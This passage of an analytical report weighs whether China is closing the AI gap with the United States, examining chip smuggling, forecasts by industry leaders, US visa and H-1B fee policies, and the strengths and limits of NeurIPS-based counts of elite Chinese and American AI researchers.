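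A bigger problem for the view that talent will close the gap is that American labs could adopt these methods because Chinese labs published them, as the AI Futures Project's argument about leaks would predict. Methods that make up for weak hardware may be an exception, because they are less useful to a lab with good hardware. To close the gap with other methods, Chinese labs would have to keep their best ideas secret long enough to benefit from them, and so far they have mostly published them.

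Smuggled chips may also explain some of the progress credited to Chinese researchers. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that data from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so that much power could run about a million of them. This is more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. If the figure is right, Chinese labs have had considerably more chips than official sales suggest.

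### The forecasts of Elon Musk and Tang Jie

In June 2026, the heads of two AI companies forecast how soon China would match Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then widely considered the best model in the world. GLM-5.2 had just come second to Fable 5 in a ranking of models for front-end coding, which produces the part of a website or app that users see. Someone on X asked when China might produce a rival to Fable 5. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, answered that it would "probably" be the first quarter of 2027. Tang Jie of Z.ai replied that it "won't take that long". In a report for the South China Morning Post, *Is China AI ready to match Anthropic’s Fable 5?*, Xinmei Shen took this to mean before the end of 2026, but Tang's quoted reply gives no date.

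Musk was in effect predicting that the gap would stay the same. Fable 5 was already out in June, so a Chinese equal in the first quarter of 2027 would arrive at least six months later and perhaps nine, which is about the lag that Wang and Epoch AI found in late 2026. Tang was predicting that the gap would shrink, at least a little. In January he had warned that it might be growing, and in June he was also promoting his own company's new model.

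As of early December 2026, Musk's forecast looks plausible and Tang's looks doubtful, though Tang's could still come true. By October, GLM-5.3 had only reached the level of the best closed models of March or April on Epoch AI's cyber index. If the lag holds, a Chinese model should match the best closed models of June around the turn of the year.

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, thinks different Chinese companies may each overtake the Americans in a different area, as ByteDance arguably has in video generation. He therefore doubts that the right thing to look for is one Chinese model overtaking one American model. He counts dozens of Chinese companies that can build competitive models, so China would stay near the frontier even if one or two of them failed. In June 2026, the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, which it had trained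 entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of the month, it was among the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

A food-delivery company probably couldn't have trained LongCat unless the necessary skills were common in China, which is good evidence for the talent view. But popularity on OpenRouter depends on price as well as quality, so LongCat's ranking doesn't show that it is at the frontier. Every company that trains its own model also needs chips that another Chinese lab could have used.

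## The view that what matters is where Chinese researchers choose to work

Many researchers educated at Chinese universities work in America and have contributed to the American lead. A third view is that governments can therefore shift the balance by making it easier or harder for these researchers to stay. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment argue for this view in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025). They consider America's pool of researchers one of its strongest long-term advantages in AI, and think it is at risk.

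In a November 2026 Washington Post article, Damien Ma, who co-wrote Carnegie's study of NeurIPS authors, argues that America's rapid progress at the frontier depends heavily on top talent from China. He wants the US government to revoke a 2020 order that keeps some Chinese graduate students out. The Chinese news site Phoenix summarized his article in *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026).

### Why one move counts twice

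When a researcher leaves an American lab for a Chinese one, America has one fewer and China has one more, so the difference between them changes by two. By Carnegie's count, China's share of elite researchers is seven percentage points larger than America's. The countries would be level if 3.5% of the 10,280 researchers Carnegie traced, about 360 people, moved from China to America.

This arithmetic gives every researcher the same value wherever they work. If compute matters as much as the AI Futures Project thinks, a researcher who moves to a lab with fewer chips gets less done, and America loses more than China gains. But one researcher can matter far more than the average. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to China and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, many American start-ups now build on Chinese open-weight models such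 as Moonshot's.

Researchers' work doesn't always benefit the country where they do it. Ma's article opens with Kaiming He, who studied at Tsinghua and in Hong Kong and then did his best-known work in China for an American company. At Microsoft's research lab in Beijing, he and his colleagues developed residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. He is now a professor at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind. Researchers can also join a Chinese company without leaving the United States, since ByteDance has offices in San Jose and Seattle.

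Some analysts object to counting researchers' moves as wins and losses. In MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem*, an analyst named Ma (not Damien Ma) argued that the "AI race mentality" makes people see a zero-sum game, when freer movement would help both countries. Ma is probably right about knowledge, since a researcher who goes home takes her experience with her and her old colleagues keep what she taught them. The argument matters less for the capability gap, which depends on how the two countries compare.

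Sheehan and Zhuang worry more about students who never come to America than about researchers already there, since 87 of the 100 researchers they followed from 2019 were still there in 2025. If they're right, this kind of change is slow, because a student who chooses a doctorate in Beijing over one in California in 2026 will finish around 2031. Unless many established researchers leave America at once, migration is a weak reason to expect China to catch up quickly.

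### Student visas

The order that Ma wants to revoke is a proclamation Donald Trump issued in May 2020, during his first term. It bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States if they have ties to institutions that support China's efforts to put civilian technology to military use, so a student's university can matter more than anything the student has done. Undergraduates are exempt, which means the proclamation affects people at the stage when many future AI researchers would move to America.

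It was one of several pressures on Chinese researchers. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long delays in renewing visas from 2018 onwards, talk of banning Chinese students altogether, and customs officers who searched researchers' phones and laptops. Prosecutors brought a series of prominent cases against Chinese researchers, and many of the cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

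The second Trump administration has gone further in some ways. It has begun to revoke the visas of Chinese students with ties to China's government, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. China Daily's *White House tightens rules for visa holders* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the administration also announced limits on how long foreign students may stay, ending a policy that dates from 1978. Student visas will now last at most four years, according to Chen (2026), in *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules*. American doctorates in computer science usually take longer than that, so many students will presumably have to ask for more time. The rule covers students of every nationality, but Chen found that it had increased anxiety among Chinese students in particular.

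Guidance from August 2026 also makes internships harder to get for foreign students, who may now take one during their studies only if their degree requires it of everyone in the program. Harvard, MIT and other universities have paused some approvals, according to *Recent Administration Policies Will Undermine the H-1B Visa Program* (2026), an explainer by the National Immigration Forum, an advocacy group. This could matter a good deal for AI, because doctoral students often get jobs at company labs through summer internships there.

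It's hard to say how much all this has changed where people work. Carnegie's study found that more Chinese researchers now stay in China. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, reports that the study points to both tighter American visa rules and job openings in China's AI industry. These changes happened at the same time, so a count of where researchers work can't separate their effects. A better test would compare students barred by the 2020 proclamation with similar students from universities it didn't cover.

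Interviews at the December 2025 NeurIPS conference suggest how the two causes combine. A Chinese student at Princeton, who was considering a job at ByteDance, told Nikkei Asia that working at the frontier of AI was possible in China too (KrASIA republished the article). The student had also considered Microsoft's lab in Beijing, but had heard a rumor that its staff couldn't use the same cloud services as their American colleagues. If the rumor was true, the student said, going straight to a Chinese company made more sense.

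On this view, two American policies work against each other. Export controls make Chinese labs less attractive to researchers, while visa restrictions make American labs less attractive or inaccessible. A student who would have gone to America for the compute may instead stay in China and help a lab there get more out of its chips.

### The H-1B fee

Most foreign graduates who want to stay at an American company need a work visa, usually the H-1B for skilled workers. Companies compete for 85,000 new H-1Bs a year, 20,000 of which are for people with advanced American degrees. Universities and nonprofit research organizations are exempt from this cap.

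In September 2025, Trump issued a proclamation that required employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B visa. Guidance issued a month later limited the fee to workers outside the United States, which spared most Chinese graduates of American universities. In June 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for 20 states that had challenged the fee (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). In September, Trump extended the fee for another year, but a second federal judge blocked it days later. The government has suspended collection while the cases continue, according to the American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy*.

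The $103,265 fee is a separate measure, which the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed in August 2026 for every petition subject to the cap. Unlike the suspended fee, it would cover graduates already in the country. McKenzie (2026) points out in *Trump Administration Proposes New Six-figure H-1B Fee* that universities wouldn't have to pay it, but companies hiring international graduates of American universities would. L'Orient Today's *Trump administration moves to impose more than $100,000 fee* reported that the rule could become final by the end of 2026. The fee was still a proposal when AIP last updated its guide on November 23, and AIP expected legal challenges.

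The proposed $103,000 fee on H-1B petitions probably matters less to the biggest AI companies than its size suggests. It adds about 10% to the first-year cost of employing a researcher who earns $1 million a year, but almost 70% for a new graduate on $150,000. When there are more applicants than visas, a rule from December 2025 already favors well-paid workers by giving jobs in the highest of four wage bands four entries in the lottery and jobs in the lowest band one entry. IFP accepts that a higher fee could direct scarce visas to the people employers value most, but thinks this one is too high and would make it harder to recruit and keep top talent. IFP even expects some of the 85,000 visas could go unused, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS issues proposed rule imposing $103k fee on cap-subject H-1B petitions* (2026). Start-ups and researchers early in their careers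 would suffer most. An established researcher may also qualify for the O-1, a visa for people of extraordinary ability.

The first fee seems to have reduced the number of H-1B petitions sent to American consulates. They received 91% fewer between September 2025 and May 2026 than in the same months a year earlier, according to the National Immigration Forum. Employers still filed enough petitions to fill the cap, most likely because they hired more people who were already in America and exempt from the fee. These figures cover all nationalities and occupations, so they don't measure how many Chinese AI researchers the fee kept out.

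A proposed fee on work permits for recent graduates could do more damage. Science and engineering graduates can currently work for up to three years after their degree without an H-1B, which gives them several tries at the visa lottery. The administration sent a proposal on fees for these permits to the White House for review in August 2026. Its text isn't public, but the fee is reportedly around $100,000. If so, many graduates who would have started at an American lab would have to leave before they could enter the lottery.

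### What China offers

China has made recruiting scientists a national priority. Over the past two years it has introduced a visa for them and offered large research grants, according to *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a New York Times report republished by The Straits Times. But the visa can do little to bring back Chinese researchers, because only those who have given up Chinese nationality need one.

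Foreigners aren't moving to China in large numbers. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in America in 2025, one researcher in China had moved the other way. That ratio reflects decades of migration, so it's a poor measure of a policy about two years old, but it does show how far China is from drawing on the whole world's talent, as America does.

The grants may do more, since Chinese citizens abroad could presumably benefit from them too. Companies also recruit directly: ByteDance, Ant Group, Kuaishou and others had booths at the 2025 NeurIPS conference in San Diego, where they looked for Chinese graduates of American universities. A doctoral student at the University of Texas estimated that about 30% of the AI researchers in the student's circle go back to China. This is only one person's impression, but it is well above the 10% of established researchers who returned in Sheehan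 and Zhuang's sample. One would expect such a difference if recent graduates are easier to win over.

Stan reports that Chinese AI and chip companies are giving out shares to keep good engineers. An engineer with shares in a growing company has a reason to stay until the shares can be sold. But these companies probably worry more about losing engineers to Chinese competitors than to American labs, and an engineer who moves from Alibaba to Tencent doesn't change the balance between China and the US.

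China's government has also reportedly limited foreign travel by some AI researchers and founders. These limits make it harder for American companies to recruit them and for secrets to leave the country. They may also discourage researchers China wants back from returning. A Chinese researcher at Google who is considering going home has to weigh the risk that she might not be free to leave again, or to attend the conferences where she used to meet colleagues.

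Restrictions on both sides probably affect ordinary researchers more than famous ones. Li, an analyst quoted in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), an article by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, expects elite researchers and founders to keep finding ways to cross borders, while students and mid-career engineers move less. "What stops moving is the tacit layer", Li says, meaning knowledge that people pass on by working together and seldom write down. An example might be how to tell early that a large training run is going wrong. Published papers and open-weight models would still cross the border, but they contain little of this knowledge.

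### The security case for restriction

Supporters of restrictions think the argument from mobility ignores what researchers can take with them. In March 2025, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, called the student visa system a "Trojan horse for Beijing". Two months later, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those with connections to the Communist Party or studying in critical fields. *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the administration also said its July 2026 visa rules would strengthen national security.

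Some on this side think the administration does too little. *If China targeted our elections, why reward it with 600,000 student visas?* (2026), a Fox News opinion piece, attacks Trump's decision to welcome large numbers of Chinese students. It argues that universities offer enormous opportunities for espionage and calls for major cuts in Chinese student visas.

A supporter of restriction can accept that nearly all Chinese researchers are honest and still think the risk is too great. One person who copied the trained parameters of a frontier model could give a rival the product of years of work, as Chinese agents do in *AI 2027*. Researchers with family in China may also face pressure from its government that their colleagues don't.

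In comments quoted by KrASIA, Sheehan replies that nobody can know how many people are spying, but that Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of American AI research. He finds it very hard to imagine that thefts could match that contribution. His argument is persuasive for routine leaks of methods, which reach competitors anyway through papers and job changes, but less so for a rare, enormous theft, which could be worth more than many researchers' work.

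Restricting student visas is a clumsy defense against that kind of theft, however. A new doctoral student has no access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models, and the companies can restrict access for staff of every nationality. ChinaFile's *The Right Way to Bring Chinese STEM Talent Back to the U.S* (2021) similarly argued that the restrictions of Trump's first term were often far broader than necessary, though some addressed legitimate concerns about technology transfer.

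The other reply is that people the United States keeps out will work for Chinese labs instead. Most of them probably would. Of the 13 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who left the United States, ten went to Chinese institutions and three to other countries. Canada, for example, has announced a faster immigration route for H-1B visa holders.

The security risk also depends on when the United States loses a researcher. A student who never gets a visa may strengthen a Chinese lab, but she brings it no American secrets. A researcher who leaves after five years at an American lab knows which ideas worked there and which wasted months of compute, and he can use much of that knowledge without stealing any files. Yao Shunyu took this kind of experience from OpenAI to Tencent, though his reasons may have had nothing to do with visas. If pressure on Chinese researchers drives more experienced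 people out of American labs, it will cause some of the leaks its supporters want to prevent.

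## How many top researchers China has, and what the counts measure

The claim that more elite AI researchers now work in China than in the United States comes mainly from the Carnegie Endowment's study of NeurIPS authors, which updates a series that began with the 2019 conference.

### Carnegie's count

In 2025 NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced 10,280 (40%) of these authors from first degree to current employer. Their data came from OpenReview, the website where researchers submit papers to the conference and list their own degrees and jobs. According to Stan, AI coding tools helped process the profiles and people checked the results.

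By place of work, China now leads the United States 41% to 34%, whereas in 2022 the United States led 46% to 27%. China's lead is much larger when researchers are counted by where they earned their first degree, 57% to 13%.

The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* puts the share of researchers working in China at 40.6% and in the United States at 34.2%. Of the 10,280 conference authors studied, that is about 4,170 and 3,520 people, a difference of roughly 660. If the conference's other authors are similar, the totals are about 10,400 in China and 8,800 in the United States.

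With a sample this large, random error is only about one percentage point. A bigger risk is that the authors Ma and Yang didn't trace differ from those they did. Doctoral students looking for jobs, for example, may keep fuller profiles than senior company staff. For the two countries to be level across the whole conference, America's share of the untraced authors would have to exceed China's by more than four percentage points. That seems unlikely, because The Economist used a different sample and also found China ahead.

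China's share of the world's elite researchers grew because the country educated more of them and kept more of those it educated. Its retention rate, the share of researchers with a Chinese first degree who work in China, rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. If retention had stayed at 57%, the larger supply alone would have raised China's share to about 33%, so each cause accounts for roughly half of the increase. Without the improvement in retention, about 700 more of the researchers in the sample would be working outside China, and the United States would probably still be ahead.

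The American retention rate is higher, at 89%, but it applies to far fewer people. South Korea keeps 77% of its researchers and Europe 60%.

### The 30-to-1 ratio and the American net gain

Carnegie's ratio of 30 to 1 is easy to mistake for a count of people who moved in 2025. The Straits Times reported it as one researcher in China making "the opposite journey" for every 30 Chinese researchers in the United States. A reader could easily conclude from this that hardly any Chinese researchers go home.

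The 30-to-1 ratio compares people with Chinese first degrees who work in the United States with people with American first degrees who work in China, so it doesn't measure how many researchers return to China. A Tsinghua graduate who leaves Google for a job in Beijing drops out of the first group but doesn't join the second, because her first degree is Chinese. In Carnegie's data, she counts as a researcher China has retained.

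The ratio also counts very few people with American first degrees who work in China. According to The Economist, about 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions have a Chinese first degree. If the same share holds in Carnegie's sample, that group has around 1,200 people, and the ratio implies that only about 40 people with American first degrees work in China. In 2022 the ratio was 46 to 1, but that year's sample was much smaller, so a few people could account for much of the change.

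The other figure is a "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These numbers compare where researchers took their first degrees with where they work now. About 3,520 researchers in the sample work in the United States and about 1,340 took their first degree there, a difference of about 2,180, which is close to the published gain. The same subtraction for China gives a loss of about 1,700. The totals include people who moved in the 1990s as well as people who moved last year.

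The two countries recruit very differently. About 2,300 of the 3,520 researchers in the United States took their first degree in another country, compared with about 100 of the 4,170 in China. China's lead therefore depends almost entirely on its own graduates, while the United States would have far fewer top researchers without immigrants.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses data from the company Zeki to track AI authors and inventors as they change countries. Its rolling average of arrivals minus departures for the United States fell from a peak of 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025. The United States can therefore have a large accumulated gain from migration and still be gaining very little now. However, the Zeki data leave out talent in China, so they're a poor guide to movement between China and the United States.

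### The series since 2019

MacroPolo, a think tank run by the Paulson Institute in Chicago, produced the 2019 and 2022 editions. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Carnegie took over the series. The table combines the three editions. The 2019 shares appear in The Economist's analysis, and the American first-degree share for 2022 comes from WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*.

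| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| China's retention rate | about a third | 57% | 69% |
| Papers accepted at NeurIPS | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |

The 2019 edition sampled only 675 researchers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025) study that later followed some of them. Its shares could easily be off by three points, but the changes since then are far too large for an error of that size to matter.

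The number of elite researchers in the United States may have grown even as the American share fell. NeurIPS accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If the number of authors grew in proportion, the number working in the United States rose by about 60%, while the number in China more than tripled.

This growth also makes "elite" a looser term than it was. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) treated NeurIPS authors as roughly the top 20% of the field, because the conference accepted 21.6% of submissions in 2019 and 25.6% in 2022. In 2025 it still accepted about a quarter, but from more than 21,000 submissions. Carnegie calls NeurIPS authors the "Navy Seals" of AI research, which overstates how select they are, since a single conference now has more than 25,000 of them.

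Published figures for 2022 don't always match. MacroPolo reported that 42% of top researchers worked in the United States and 28% in China, while Carnegie now gives 46% and 27%. The share with Chinese first degrees has also changed, from 47% to 46%. Carnegie probably reclassified some of the older data when it prepared the new edition. Choices such as how to count someone with two employers, or whether to leave out people whose employer is unknown, can change the percentages in a small sample by a few points.

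Comparisons with 2025 should use Carnegie's figures for both years. The American share falls by eight percentage points if MacroPolo's 42% is compared with Carnegie's 34%, but by twelve in Carnegie's own series. China overtakes the United States in both comparisons.

### Other headcounts

In March 2026, before Carnegie published its study, The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025, with almost 4,000 authors. It found that about 37% of the researchers worked in Chinese organizations and 32% in American ones. It put China's retention rate at 68%, up from 58% in 2022. Both sets of figures are close to Carnegie's, which is reassuring, but if the conference is unrepresentative, both studies are biased in the same way.

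The Economist also ranked countries by the number of first authors working in each, according to a note to the chart, reproduced in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026). China had 2,152 and the United States 1,810. The first author of an AI paper has usually done most of the work, and counting only first authors avoids giving a country extra credit for long author lists. China still leads by 19%, the same margin as in Carnegie's count of all authors.

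The Economist adds that China could have twice as many top researchers as America by 2028 if the trend of the past decade continues. The arithmetic is plausible, since the ratio of Chinese to American researchers in Carnegie's data doubled from about 0.6 in 2022 to 1.2 in 2025. But part of that increase came from China retaining more of its researchers, and its retention rate, at 69%, is already well above Europe's and can't rise much further.

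Digital Science, a company with a large database of research publications, counts a much broader group and finds a much larger Chinese lead. In July 2025 it reported 30,000 active AI researchers in China, 20,000 in the European Union and 10,000 in the United States, according to Future Campus' *China Has AI Lift Off*. Ma's Washington Post article, as Phoenix summarizes it, uses newer Digital Science figures of 51,000 for China and 14,000 for the United States. Workforce growth alone is unlikely to explain a 70% increase in China's count in little more than a year, so the company may also have widened its definition or improved its coverage.

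Students make up 47% of China's researchers in the Digital Science data, compared with about 30% in the West. If students are excluded, China has roughly 2.8 researchers for every one in America, down from about 3.6. That is still a far larger lead than China has at NeurIPS, so its advantage seems to be greatest among researchers who don't publish at the most selective conferences.

Stanford HAI's ranking of countries by AI talent doesn't show whether the United States has more researchers than China, because it uses data from Zeki that cover only talent outside China. *Inside the AI Index* (2026) therefore only appears to contradict the findings above when it describes the United States as home to the most AI researchers and developers "of any country by far". The full Stanford HAI report counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, followed by 50,460 in India and 48,520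 in Germany.

The total of 220,520 is also almost 16 times Digital Science's figure for the United States. Zeki looks for people who have produced research, datasets or models, which is a broader group than a database of publications covers. Because the definitions differ so much, comparing one organization's number for the United States with another's number for China makes little sense.

### The university pipeline

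In 2020 Chinese universities awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering, and American universities about 500,000. China has about four times America's population, so it doesn't produce more of these graduates per person. Around two-fifths of Chinese university students study science, technology, engineering or mathematics, roughly double the American share, according to The Economist.

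Chinese universities have also added courses in AI itself. MIT Technology Review (2024) quotes Ruihan Huang, a lead author on MacroPolo's 2022 edition, as saying that the universities offered some 2,000 AI majors by then. Most of these programs are too new to have had their full effect. A student who entered one in 2020 would finish a first degree in 2024 and, if she went straight into a doctorate, would probably finish that around 2029.

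Nine of the ten universities where the most NeurIPS 2025 authors earned their undergraduate degrees are in China. Tsinghua accounts for 4% of the authors, while MIT, the leading American university, accounts for 1%.

MIT Technology Review reported at the time that the number of NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees rose from about 100 in 2009 to nearly 1,000 in 2018, and that roughly three-quarters of them then worked outside China. If Carnegie's 57% holds for the whole conference, there were more than 14,000 such authors in 2025, and fewer than a third of them worked abroad.

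Tech Buzz China and China Research Collective's *China AI Atlas* uses OpenReview profiles to sort 10,969 researchers by the year they finished their doctorates. The 2023 group was 7.9 times as large as the 2015 group, and 79% of those with Chinese doctorates now work in China. Some of the growth is probably an artifact, since people who finished in 2015 and later left research are less likely to have a current profile. The 2025 group includes 596 people with doctorates from Chinese universities.

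That last number is tiny compared with 1.7 million bachelor's degrees. Most science graduates never go into AI research, and few of those who do publish at a leading conference. The total number of degrees therefore poorly predicts how many researchers a frontier lab can hire, though a large supply of ordinary engineers still helps companies build data centers and use models.

### Papers as a measure of talent

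China's lead depends heavily on what one counts. In the table below, the last column divides the Chinese figure by the American one.

| Measure | China | United States | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active AI researchers | 51,000 | 14,000 | 3.6 | Digital Science, via Phoenix |
| Share of AI publications, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% | 2.4 | Stanford HAI |
| Share of AI citations, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% | 1.6 | Stanford HAI |
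| First authors at NeurIPS 2025 | 2,152 | 1,810 | 1.2 | The Economist |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 41 | 46 | 0.9 | Stanford HAI |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 30 | 50 | 0.6 | Stanford HAI |

The United States does better on more selective measures, but its lead is shrinking even among the most-cited papers. In 2021 it had 64 of the top 100, and China had 33. A paper with authors in both countries counts once for each. Epoch AI selects notable models for advances in performance, historical importance or heavy citation, and the figures for these models reflect chips as well as talent.

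A more basic problem is that counting NeurIPS authors would overstate China's share of the best researchers. The Economist points out that America's leading talent is increasingly concentrated in secretive labs, and that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion.

Publication counts seem to be missing more of the research done at companies. Companies produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of those from 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Yet in 2025 they produced 87 of the 95 notable models, while universities working alone produced one. Carnegie's ranking of institutions may show the same shift. Google employed the most elite researchers in 2022, and Peking University did in 2025. Peking University has grown stronger, but Google could also have lost first place because it let its staff publish less.

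A fairly small number of uncounted American researchers would erase China's lead, which is about 1,640 people across all of NeurIPS. OpenAI's GPT-5 had 483 contributors, including some who worked on marketing and design, so three or four teams of that size would be enough if none of their members published at the conference. Some of them do publish there, and Chinese companies also have researchers who don't. But the two countries are probably closer than Carnegie's 41% to 34%, and the US may well still be ahead among people who work on frontier models.

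Writing a good paper also takes different skills from training a large model. A doctoral student can publish at NeurIPS by proving a theorem, or by using eight chips to test a new way to compress models. Neither teaches her how to manage a training run on tens of thousands of chips. People learn that mainly by doing it, so researchers in a country with fewer large data centers have fewer chances to learn.

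Still, conference research and frontier work overlap. According to Carnegie, NeurIPS authors work on making computation more efficient, compressing models and transferring knowledge between them, all of which help a lab that is short of chips. DeepSeek's mostly Chinese-educated team also shows that Chinese universities can produce people who go on to train very good models.

The very best researchers may matter most for the frontier, and the evidence on them is older and favors the United States. MacroPolo separated a top 2% from its broader top 20%. In 2022, researchers with Chinese first degrees made up 47% of the broader group but only 26% of the top 2%. For researchers with American first degrees, the shares were 18% and 28%. Relative to their numbers in the broader group, American-educated researchers were nearly three times as likely as Chinese-educated ones to be in the top 2%. MacroPolo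 also described the United States as "far and away" the leading place for the top 2% to work.

Shares of the top 2% are less reliable because the group is small, and China was catching up quickly. Its share by origin had been only about a tenth in 2019, MIT Technology Review reported. The website AI World names three best papers from NeurIPS 2025, led by researchers at Alibaba's Qwen lab, Princeton and the University of Washington. The Chinese paper came from a lab that trains some of the country's leading models, while both American papers came from universities. This would fit with the top American labs not publishing their best work, though three papers are little evidence about the two countries' best researchers.

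## Chinese-born researchers in American labs, and how many go home

Carnegie counts everyone who works at Google or MIT on the American side, including the many who come from China. The United States can draw on a good part of China's talent as well as its own if most of these Chinese researchers stay, but if many leave, American labs are training their competitors.

### How large the group is

In 2019, 31% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions had earned their first degree in the United States and 27% in China, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. By 2022, the Chinese-educated group was slightly larger, at 38% against 37%. The shares of other immigrants shrank, with Europe's falling from 11% to 6% and India's from 11% to 7%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US AI's 'Hidden Ally' China*, which uses MacroPolo's data.

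The Carnegie Endowment found that the Chinese-educated share rose by another four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. Its starting figure may not be 38%, so the 2025 share may not be 42%. The 38% comes from MacroPolo's original data for 2022, and Carnegie's version of those data differs by up to four points on other measures.

The Economist's figure for 2025 is only 35%. Its sample included nearly 1,300 authors at American institutions, so random error should be no more than about three points, too little to explain the gap between 35% and 42%. About 1,800 researchers in Carnegie's sample have a Chinese first degree and work outside China. Even if all of them worked in the United States, they would be 52% of the researchers there. Carnegie's other figures therefore limit the share to 52% at most, but they can't show which estimate is right.

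By the same method, researchers with American first degrees make up about 34%. So the Chinese-educated group probably makes up between a third and two-fifths of top researchers at American institutions, and is about as large as the American-educated group, or larger.

This share has held up even though more Chinese graduates stay in China, because there are so many more Chinese graduates overall. If the number of elite researchers in the United States rose by about 60% between 2022 and 2025, American institutions had about 50% more Chinese-educated authors at the end of that period than at the start, even on The Economist's lower figure.

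### Inside the companies

Staff lists would be better evidence about frontier models than conference papers, but few are public.

The best-documented case is Meta. In June 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a new Superintelligence Lab and named 11 researchers who were joining it. All 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to a New York Times report based on a memo the newspaper had seen (Metz and Tan, 2025, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*). The evidence is good, but it covers only 11 people, whom Meta had picked for an announcement.

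A leaked roster covers more of the lab but is less reliable. According to Phoenix's summary of a Washington Post article by Damien Ma, it put the share of the original team from China at 50%. "From China" could refer to birth, nationality or education, and the list is unofficial, so its accuracy depends on whoever compiled it. Still, the figure is roughly in line with the memo. Three people familiar with Meta's AI teams also told Metz and Tan that new hires hear a joke that they should know two languages, Hack (Meta's in-house programming language) and Mandarin.

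The share looks much lower at OpenAI. The Economist found that 15% of the contributors to GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, or about 72 people if that covers all 483 credited. The share among researchers would be higher if few of the 72 worked in marketing or design. If only half of the 483 were researchers and all 72 were among them, their share would be about 30%, not far below the conference figure.

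The Economist's measure also leaves out people who were born in China but earned all their degrees elsewhere. Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of computer vision, grew up in Sichuan and studied at Princeton, so she would count as American in Carnegie's data. Counting by doctorate would miss even more people. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives the example of Jing Li, a core member of the teams behind OpenAI's image and video generators. She studied physics at Peking University before earning her doctorate at MIT.

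When OpenAI launched its Images 2.0 model by livestream in April 2026, people on social media remarked on how many of the young researchers around its chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared to be ethnically Chinese. The livestream is weak evidence of how many OpenAI researchers were born in China, because some of those on screen may have grown up in California, and a team chosen to appear on a livestream isn't a representative sample of the company.

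At Elon Musk's xAI, at least two of the 12 founders, Zihang Dai and Guodong Zhang, earned their first degrees in China. A count by birthplace would add Greg Yang, another founder, who was born in China but went to Harvard. Comparable figures for Anthropic and Google do not seem to be public. The available figures range from 15% for everyone credited on GPT-5 to 64% for Meta's 11 announced hires, but they measure things too different to average meaningfully. Still, they make it implausible that the Chinese-educated researchers in the conference data all work at universities rather than on frontier models.

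### The 87 who stayed

The best evidence on departures is Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up of MacroPolo's 2019 sample. Exactly 100 researchers in that sample had a Chinese first degree and were at an American institution. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

Forty-one of the 87 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research. Many had moved from universities to companies since 2019. More than half of those at companies worked for one of seven technology giants, including Google, Meta and Nvidia. Three of the 87 had founded start-ups in the United States.

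In the Nikkei Asia article that KrASIA republished, Sheehan called it "honestly quite surprising" how well the United States had kept these researchers. Studies across many disciplines had found a sharp rise in the number of Chinese-origin researchers leaving, and the six years included a pandemic and the prosecutions of Chinese scientists. Yet 87% is close to the historical norm, since around 90% of Chinese students who came to America for doctorates used to stay long term.

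With only 100 people, the true share that went to China could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%. The bigger limitation is that all 100 were already publishing at a leading conference from an American institution in 2019, so the sample excludes anyone who had gone home before then or arrived later. By 2025 most had permanent jobs, and many presumably had green cards, houses and children at school, so they had far more to give up by leaving than a student who finishes a doctorate in 2026.

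The study also covers a period when China had less to offer. DeepSeek's R1, which convinced many people that a Chinese lab could do work near the frontier, appeared in January 2025, so a survey that ended that year would include few of the people who changed their minds because of it.

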